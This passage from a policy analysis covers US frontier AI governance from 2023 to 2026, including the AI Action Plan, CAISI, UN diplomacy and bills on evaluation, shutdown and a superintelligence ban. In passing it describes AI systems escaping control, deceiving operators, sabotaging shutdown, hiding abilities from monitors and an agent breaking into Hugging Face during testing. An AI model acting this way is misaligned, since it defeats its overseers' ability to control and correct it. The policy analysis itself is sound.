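The answer can be read as a polite refusal. The Pentagon's chief information officer had used the China argument against a pause in 2023, and American officials had used it since. It can justify continuing for as long as any rival exists. Vance did not propose asking China, and the administration's official policy was dominance, which a joint pause would not normally achieve. He had also told the Paris audience, referring to purchases of cheap surveillance cameras and telecoms equipment, that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term". The same distrust would make it hard to negotiate a treaty.

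Mowshowitz is more hopeful in *AI #117*. He takes Vance to be open to a pause if it is necessary and China joins, and calls this an "opening bid" much better than he had expected. Vance had not denied that AI might get out of control or argued that a pause would be wrong in itself. The only obstacle he mentioned was what China would do, and inspections of chips and data centers could in principle address that.

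The hopeful reading fits Vance's words better, but it infers too much from them. Someone who says "I can't stop if my rival doesn't" has not promised to stop if the rival does. Vance might have had other objections, such as the cost to American companies or foreign inspectors in their data centers, and Douthat did not ask about them. Verified Chinese participation would therefore have met the objection he raised without guaranteeing his agreement. An unprepared answer from a vice president is also weak evidence of what the president would have decided.

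Vance's fear of AI controlled by China did not fully answer Douthat's question, which was about AI escaping control. If American developers could no longer control their models, continuing to build them would not obviously protect anyone from China, and Chinese developers working on similar models might well have the same problem. Vance's objection is strongest when the warning sign is ambiguous, because a country that stops over a false alarm could lose its lead for nothing. It is much weaker once the loss of control is clear, which suggests that a treaty would have had a better chance with a narrow trigger backed by strong evidence than with a broad one.

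### Which limits were still possible

By the summer of 2025, some kinds of limits on AI had much better prospects than others. Voluntary commitments fit the new policy easily. So did testing that companies agreed to, if officials could present it as a national security matter, and the survival of the AI Safety Institute suggests they could.

A new reporting duty was less likely. The quarterly reports that Commerce had proposed would have burdened companies very little, so the burden alone can hardly explain why Trump removed the duty they were based on. A narrower requirement to report thefts or security weaknesses might have appealed to an administration that promised to protect American models from adversaries. Requiring a license to release a model would have conflicted with Vance's argument about incumbents.

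A tripwire halt that bound only American companies had almost no chance, because it would have risked the outcome Vance described. A halt that also bound China remained possible in theory, but it would have needed inspections that Washington trusted. Given the reported objection to multilateralism in Paris, it would probably also have needed to give American testers the final say over American models. Nobody in the administration is on record as proposing such an agreement in these months.

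Nobody asked Vance about a ban on superintelligence, and the interview gives no reason to think he would have accepted one. If China had joined a ban, the United States would not have had to fear losing a race, but it would still have had to give up building the most powerful AI systems, which Vance had promised in Paris would be built in America. Trump would also have had to abandon the policy he had signed in his first week.

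## The AI Action Plan and the rejection of global AI governance

The federal AI Safety Institute outlasted the 2023 executive order, but on June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory.

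The announcement also listed more specific duties. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead the government's unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for back doors in foreign models and represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

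MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, read *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. He was largely right about testing, since companies had always taken part by agreement. But the announcement did not mention models that escape human control, a danger Biden's order had listed. The words "such as" allow for risks the announcement does not name, but "demonstrable" is a hard standard for this one to meet, because testers can show only warning signs, such as a model that deceives them, before control is actually lost.

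The institute's duty to resist foreign regulation also matters for any treaty. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, institutes like this one would decide whether a model was too dangerous to keep developing. Other governments might doubt the neutrality of a tester whose job included opposing their rules.

### What the Action Plan set out to remove

On July 23 the administration published the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, acting national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan recommended actions for federal agencies and put no new duty on AI developers. AGORA's *2025 AI Action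 Plan* (2025) classifies it as applying mainly to the government.

Much of the plan's first part is about removing regulatory requirements. Kratsios's office would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. The budget office would then work with every agency to revise or repeal whatever "unnecessarily" hinders AI development or use, including informal guidance and agreements between agencies.

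The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would review all the investigations it had begun under Biden to ensure that none relied on a theory of liability that "unduly" burdened AI innovation. It would also try to change or cancel past orders and settlements that imposed such a burden. The FTC was the only agency that might have punished a company for breaking its 2023 promises to the White House. A company that lied about its safety tests could still expect enforcement action, since punishing fraud is unlikely to count as an undue burden, but the review gave FTC staff a reason to avoid doubtful cases.

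The plan also put financial pressure on the states. Agencies with discretionary money for AI would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. Congress had just dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation after opposition, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thought it was unclear whether an executive branch attempt would meet the same resistance. Trump went further that December with an executive order on state AI laws.

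The White House promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but it did not define "prudent". A legislature considering a law to halt dangerous training runs would have had to guess whether its state would lose federal money for passing it.

Two other passages in the Action Plan bear directly on limits for frontier models. In the first, the White House wrote that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", an objection more to what might have followed the reports than to the reports themselves. In the second, it called for more open-weight models and wrote that the choice between an open and a closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer". The Commerce Department's 2024 advice on these models had left open the possibility of restricting them.

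### What could support a limit

The same plan includes many of the things a government would need before it could halt a dangerous model. The White House warned that leading models might soon create "novel national security risks", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI would test frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The tests were partly meant to provide intelligence about rivals. American models were ahead, so a danger found in one would indicate what foreign adversaries would soon have.

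The White House also admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that their developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It proposed a research program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, on three problems:

- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model;
- control, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it tries to;
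- robustness against people who deliberately trick or corrupt a model.

The stated purpose of the research was to make AI dependable enough for military use, but it would be equally useful for a tripwire halt, because better interpretability would help testers decide whether a model poses an "unacceptable" risk. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, welcomed both the research and testing proposals.

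The administration wanted enforceable rules on synthetic DNA. Laboratories can order it from commercial suppliers, and a terrorist might do the same with the help of an AI model. The plan would require any institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The government would create ways to enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The White House thus considered voluntary commitments insufficient for university laboratories but continued to rely on them for the companies whose models might help design a pathogen.

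The export proposals would keep advanced chips away from adversaries. The Commerce Department would explore using features on the chips to verify their location and watch more closely for smuggling through third countries. Inspectors for an AI treaty would also need to know where the chips are. If the location checks worked, the United States would have developed one of the tools for verifying an international halt, although nobody in the White House proposed using it that way.

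### A test that nobody has to act on

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model and finds that it can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. The plan gives CAISI no power to delay the release and names no official who must decide what to do, so the company could add safeguards or release the model the next day. The plan also sets no penalty for refusing the test. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had at least instructed the institute to send its findings and recommendations to the developer.

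The AI Action Plan comes closest to giving evaluations legal consequences when it recommends that regulators "explore the use of evaluations in their application of existing law". A bank regulator, for example, might use an evaluation to check whether a lending model breaks the rules on discrimination. But no existing federal law limited how dangerous a frontier model could be, so regulators had no such limit to enforce through evaluations.

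The plan goes into more detail about what should happen after an accident. Its precautions are sensible, but they start after harm has begun. CAISI and others would add AI to the standards and equipment of incident response teams, and the government's cybersecurity playbooks would cover AI system failures.

### Resisting international bodies from the inside

The White House complained that too many of the AI governance proposals from the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and several other organizations favored "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values. It added that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

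The Action Plan recommended that the State and Commerce departments use their position in these bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. It did not recommend leaving them. Tech Policy Press called the administration's attitude to such organizations often inconsistent, and suggested that the regulations might bother it more than the Chinese influence did. That suggestion is probably right, but staying in an organization to stop it from adopting rules is not inconsistent.

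The administration opposed restrictions on American developers that other countries had helped to write, but it supported some other international restrictions. It wanted allies to copy American export controls and was prepared to use tariffs against those that sold China what American companies were barred from selling. It preferred to arrange this with groups of willing countries, "avoiding the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies".

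### Two speeches at the United Nations

On September 23, 2025, Trump surprised arms control experts with a proposal to the UN General Assembly. According to Fluegel (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, he promised that the United States would lead a campaign to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI for verification. The convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has never had an inspection system. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that Washington had opposed one for more than two decades and finds little substance in the offer. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Trump also wanted nuclear weapons development to stop, and spoke of weapons "so powerful that we just can't ever use them".

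This scheme would have used AI to inspect laboratories rather than placing AI under inspection. Still, Trump, who distrusted international bodies, had publicly offered to help enforce a worldwide ban on a technology he considered too dangerous to use. A ban on superintelligence would take the same form, but he did not consider AI too dangerous to use.

The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United Nations' unofficial summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, has "centralized control in global governance", which would leave room for less centralized governance. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* gives the first, broader wording, which American diplomats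 later repeated. Kratsios also described "so-called 'existential risks'", social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that endanger progress.

The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the Assembly's disarmament committee on October 27, was an attempt to reconcile the two speeches. It called compliance with arms control agreements essential and said that AI could help verify limits on other weapons and was expected to "increase confidence in arms control agreements". But it did not accept limits on AI itself, and called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive".

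### The scientific panel and the New Delhi declaration

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a "global dialogue" on its governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity, publish an annual report summarizing existing research, and have no regulatory power.

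When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American representative calling the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* notes that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor.

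The administration objected to the panel's existence, although an annual summary of research is a mild form of overreach. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agreed the work was safe. Someone would have to report whether they agreed, and a panel of this kind is an obvious candidate.

Later that month, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios shortened his formula to "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He said governance "must be local". At home he wanted rules for particular sectors and uses, with a medical regulator handling medical AI, for example. He also supported a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. He did not suggest who should be responsible for a frontier model that can help with both hacking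 and bioweapons, which does not fit neatly into any one sector.

The Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios spoke before the summit had issued its leaders' statement. The United States then signed that statement, the New Delhi Declaration, with more than 80 other countries, including China, Russia and Iran. According to MeriTalk, the declaration is non-binding and emphasizes "industry-led voluntary measures". A year earlier in Paris, the administration had refused to sign another non-binding text. It was evidently willing to sign alongside China as long as the text left companies free to decide.

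### "Stop AI"

The October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence put the administration in an awkward position because some of its own supporters, including Steve Bannon, had signed it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also names Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, and judges that the call "couldn't be further" from the White House's views. Reuters, in The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025), reported that many in the US government had opposed such pauses as unwarranted and harmful to growth.

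The closest thing to a White House response came from Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser on AI who, according to Fortune (2025), helped write the Action Plan. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Krishnan called the statement a "Stop AI" letter and endorsed the criticism of Dean Ball, who had left the White House that summer. Ball argued that people were signing a pleasant sentence and would like it much less as a policy, with a global authority powerful enough to stop everyone.

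Mowshowitz objects that declining to build superintelligence is not the same as stopping all AI, and that Krishnan did not expect superintelligence soon. This is a correct reading of the statement. Ball's point is harder to dismiss, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would have banned ordinary commercial training runs. Krishnan's comment was one adviser's social media post, not an official decision, but nothing in the administration's policy contradicted it.

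### The race with China

Officials most often cited the race with China as their reason for avoiding limits. Sacks said in October 2025 that China was the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise "to basically beat us in AI". By June 2026, after leaving his post as White House AI czar, he was putting the American lead at six to nine months and warning against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would have to approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. He said "every month counts" in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

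On these figures, if every American developer stopped for a month and China did not, the United States would lose between a ninth and a sixth of its lead. But a tripwire halt would normally stop one model at one company, and Sacks himself had described five major American companies competing closely at the frontier. The other four could preserve the lead while the fifth repaired its model. However, because the five are so close together, they are quite likely to reach the same dangerous capability at about the same time, and then none would be left to preserve the lead.

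In that case only an agreement with China would answer the objection. Three days after the Action Plan came out, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which acknowledges "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calls for global solidarity. At the Security Council, China's vice-minister urged countries to reach a consensus on AI governance. Beijing gave up little by making such statements, and the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published the safety frameworks they promised. Offering a specific limit with inspections was the way to find out whether China meant it, but the Trump administration did not publicly make such an offer in 2025.

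### Distrust of international bodies

The administration had some grounds for its suspicion of the UN. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how China built up its influence there. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI, development and national sovereignty. The resolution came from a group of eighty countries and UN entities that China chairs jointly with Zambia. Kratsios also argued that central control in the name of safety makes tyrannical use of AI more likely. This argument has some force against a worldwide ban, which would need inspectors to watch most of the world's advanced chips.

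The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, replied directly in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* that regulation would remain with "sovereign jurisdictions". After the vote on the panel, Spain's representative argued that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone. The United States was outside the majority in opposing the UN's work on AI, and its opposition made it easier for China to lead that work.

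An AI treaty does not need the UN. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of nuclear missiles, and each sent its own inspectors to the other's sites. A similar treaty with China would give no power to a global bureaucracy. It would still let foreign inspectors into American data centers, which the administration might well have refused, but Kratsios made a different objection. Axios (2025) pointed out that his approach risks leaving the United States outside any global agreement for dealing with an AI disaster.

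### Doubt about extreme risk

Sacks made the fullest case against the fear of superintelligence in a post on X in August 2025, which Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, sets out. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote, and he gave four arguments:

1. People had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the rest behind. Instead, the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another.
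2. Open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, so no company could monopolize AI.
3. Different companies would build specialized products on top of general models, so a single superintelligence would not capture all the value.
4. Models still needed people to prompt them and check their work. At setting their own objectives they were "still at zero".

The first three are good arguments against one company or one machine ruling the world, but they do little to address the risk of bioweapons. If five companies and several free models can all help to make a pathogen, competition has made the problem worse. Competition also doesn't protect against a flaw that all the models share.

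The fourth argument does address loss of control, but only for the abilities models had in the summer of 2025. Sacks accepted this limit, writing in the same post, "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change" (quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). His view was therefore a reason to reject an immediate ban, but a much weaker reason to reject a tripwire halt, which would impose little burden until the danger appeared.

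Yoshua Bengio argued the opposing view at the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke. He said that AI could surpass humans at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions. The White House had itself acknowledged two months earlier that it did not clearly understand the inner workings of frontier models. If nobody can reliably predict what a system will do, it is hard to be sure that it poses no extreme risk.

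CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* connects the rejection of global rules to this doubt about large-scale risks, so new evidence of danger could in principle have changed the policy, and in the spring of 2026 some did. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to discuss government reviews of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their new models. This evidence concerned cyberattacks, a risk officials had recognized all along, rather than the loss of control that Kratsios had dismissed.

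### Where intervention could fit

An international ban on superintelligence would have contradicted the administration's stated policy at almost every point. The administration was pursuing dominance in AI, and a ban would have required it to give up the most powerful form. It also totally rejected global rules on AI and considered the risk behind the ban an ideological fixation.

A national security test followed by government intervention was compatible with that policy. Officials already accepted that frontier models might soon help people make weapons or break into computer networks, and they wanted an American agency to find out first. They were also willing to make private companies forgo sales for the sake of security, as they did with export controls. The line about leaving release decisions to developers and Lutnick's promise to stop limiting innovators both conflicted with such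 intervention, but a president could set either aside in an emergency without abandoning the race.

The AI Action Plan did not specify what should happen after a failed test, or create a legal power to enforce it. If the administration added such a step, it would most likely be narrow, with American testers, a trigger tied to weapons or hacking, and the final decision left to the White House.

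## Congress: licensing proposals, evaluation bills and the fight over state laws

A president can order reports and tests under existing statutes, but only Congress can create a licensing agency with lasting power to penalize AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for such an agency on May 16, 2023.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. The agency would set safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the companies.

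Altman's licensing proposal went well beyond the pledges the White House obtained that July. An agency that can withdraw a license after a failed test can impose a tripwire halt, although Altman did not specify the scale or the test result at which a company would lose its license. He did not support a pause, but he told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. By his account, the six-month pause would have affected OpenAI less than the public argument suggested.

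Another witness, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter, also wanted an agency, while IBM's Christina Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Altman later changed his mind, so supporters of licensing could no longer cite the leading company's backing. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

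### Two Senate frameworks

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the 2023 hearing, and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a one-page framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. The framework would also let people sue AI companies for harm.

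Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing proposal had no compute threshold. Its example of a general-purpose model was GPT-4, which was already on sale, whereas the White House pledges and the 10²⁶-operation threshold in Biden's order exempted nearly every model on the market. The proposal was one of the broadest federal limits put forward in the period, but it did not specify how dangerous a model had to be before the licensing body would deny it a license.

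Four other senators were more exact about a smaller set of dangers. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) published a framework on extreme risks, by which they meant help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or meant for sensitive fields such as bioengineering. The government would step in at three points:

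- Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of AI hardware would check their customers and report certain transactions.
- Developers would notify the government before a covered training run, and build in safeguards during it.
- Developers would need a license to release the finished model, and the type of license would determine how widely they could share it.

A developer that could not make its model safe against the four dangers would have to keep it off the market. The proposal would not halt training, and it did not cover a model that escaped its developer's control. The senators left open whether the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a coordinating body or a new agency should run the system.

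Neither framework was a bill, though Romney's group introduced one in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. Romney then retired. A separate bipartisan group led by the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had spent much of 2023 hearing from experts. Its May 2024 roadmap recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research but no licensing system.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

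Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill, which dropped their earlier licensing proposal, would create a testing program in the Energy Department within 90 days and require developers to take part.

The bill covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer is anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, including anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so the duties can begin before the model exists. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition of a covered system, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by resolution. This would make the threshold very hard to update, and as algorithms improved, developers could match the capabilities of covered models while staying below it.

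Developers would have to give the department a model's code, training data and weights on request. Biden's order had only required them to describe how they guarded the weights. Government testers could do much more with the weights, but thieves would also have another place to steal them from. The bill has no rule on how the department should protect them.

The tests would be classified. The department would use testers as skilled as real attackers, bring in outside assessors where feasible, and give each company a report on the risks. The tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of its operators, and a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets".

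Some of these definitions are very broad. For example, a system is out of control if it "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which would include a customer service chatbot that gives medical advice against its instructions. Such a broad definition does little harm in a program that collects data, but almost every model would fail if the same definition triggered a halt.

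Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as forcing developers to submit their models for testing before release. That is a fair summary of the aim, but the text is weaker. It forbids anyone to deploy a covered system unless they are participating in the program and supplying the information the department requests. A company that does both may release its model before the department finishes its tests, or even if the model fails them.

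The penalty for refusing to participate, or for deploying without participating, is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

### What the bill would do about superintelligence

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be given, all three of these characteristics: it can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, it can match or exceed humans at most mental tasks, and it may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

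Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. The bill would not ban superintelligence, but the department would prepare options, "including potential nationalization", for "preventing or managing" it if it seemed likely to arise. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware, which it would update every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

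Two months after the White House published a plan to dominate AI, a Republican senator backed a bill that would have the government study ways to prevent superintelligence. Congress would still have to choose one of them and pass another law.

The bill would bind every developer above the threshold whose system is for use in American commerce. The Secretary of Energy would test these systems, and developers that refused to cooperate would face the fine and the bar on deployment. Whatever the results, the tests would lead only to a report with recommendations, and the company would decide how to respond. Only Congress could repeal the law early, although a president who disliked it could appoint a secretary who requested little and tested leniently.

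The bill contains most of the elements of a tripwire halt: a public tester, access to the weights, a list of dangers and a serious penalty. Congress could complete the halt for releases by barring deployment until the secretary found that the model did not pose a specified danger. Stopping a training run would require an additional power, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company.

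The bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted lighter federal regulation and fewer state laws. A year later it had not received a vote. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Senators normally fast-track a bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, so the blocked attempts do not show how a full vote would have gone.

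### Ninety-nine to one

States had begun to legislate where Congress had not. The day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, California's governor signed a law requiring the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

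The industry's main request to Congress was preemption, a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz's version made the moratorium a condition of certain federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

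The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium once the deal had collapsed, yet continued to support preemption. Many of the objections concerned child safety, artists' rights and the authority of the states, so the vote was not an endorsement of limits on frontier AI. But it did show that Congress would not remove state rules without replacing them.

### Preemption by order and by draft

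On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The action plan had already threatened some of the states' federal funding. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found burdensome, and made states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money. It also directed Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress.

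An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal statute overrode it. The day after the order, the office of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trump's own request for legislation lends some support to that claim.

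In its March 20 legislative framework, the White House (2026) asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws against fraud and child abuse, decide where data centers go, and control their own use of AI. But they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or to penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. The White House also asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI".

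Together, these requests would have left the training of frontier models almost unregulated. They would have prevented states from imposing a halt and ruled out both of the agencies that Altman and Blumenthal had proposed in 2023. The framework did ask Congress to make sure that national security agencies understood frontier models and had plans to "mitigate potential concerns", in consultation with developers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill could arguably fit within that request, since it gives the work to an existing department.

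In June 2026 two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would preempt state AI laws for three years in exchange for new federal provisions. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that the draft would write existing federal AI programs into law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it also outlined transparency rules and security testing for frontier models. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

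The draft grew into the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so no state could exceed the federal standard. In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would instead set a minimum standard, preempting only weaker state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed. Under the revised version, California could still stop a dangerous training run that the federal government allowed.

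### Bills to switch AI off

Congress came closest to an enforceable stop order with the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

The bill applies to a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. For comparison, an H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed without sparsity performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If it rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours:

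50 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ operations.

This threshold is slightly below the 10²⁶ line, but it would rise as computing became cheaper. The Homeland Security Department would revise the definitions every year without waiting for Congress, which is better than the arrangement in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

The secretary could issue an order after determining that an incident occurred. Incidents would include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from a monitor, pursuing a goal nobody gave it, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court, but the request to reconsider would not suspend the order. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

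Unlike the testing bill, the Kill Switch Act has a real consequence, because it would let the secretary issue an order after an incident. However, incidents count only if they happen outside testing, which is the reverse of how a tripwire should work. The secretary could issue an order if a model resisted shutdown in a customer's office, but not if a laboratory found the same behavior in testing. The bill's listed shutdown measures also cover only running a model and giving people access to it, not training.

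Two days before the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

In September 2026, Kennedy, whose question had prompted Altman's licensing proposal, planned to introduce a Senate bill requiring a shutdown mechanism. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found senators of both parties doubtful that any AI bill would advance. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed the unfinished work on election security and the budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

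### The bill to ban superintelligence

No member of Congress is known to have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence between 2023 and 2025. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In March, he had introduced *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would have slowed AI indirectly until Congress passed a law to protect the public. The bill went to Cruz's committee.

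Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department wrote safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before deployment. A person who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty". The government would also have to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

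The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar is stricter than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, which scientific consensus and public support could lift. It may also apply much sooner than its name suggests. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", without requiring the autonomy or self-modification in Hawley's definition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. A strict regulator could apply some of these to models already in use.

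The sponsors justified the proposed ban partly by citing the companies' promises. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic saying that they would stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and argues that none had taken meaningful steps to honor this. That is a good argument for making the promises enforceable, but a law that did so would require a halt only if models outran their safeguards. To justify a permanent ban, the sponsors would also have to claim that no safeguard will ever be good enough.

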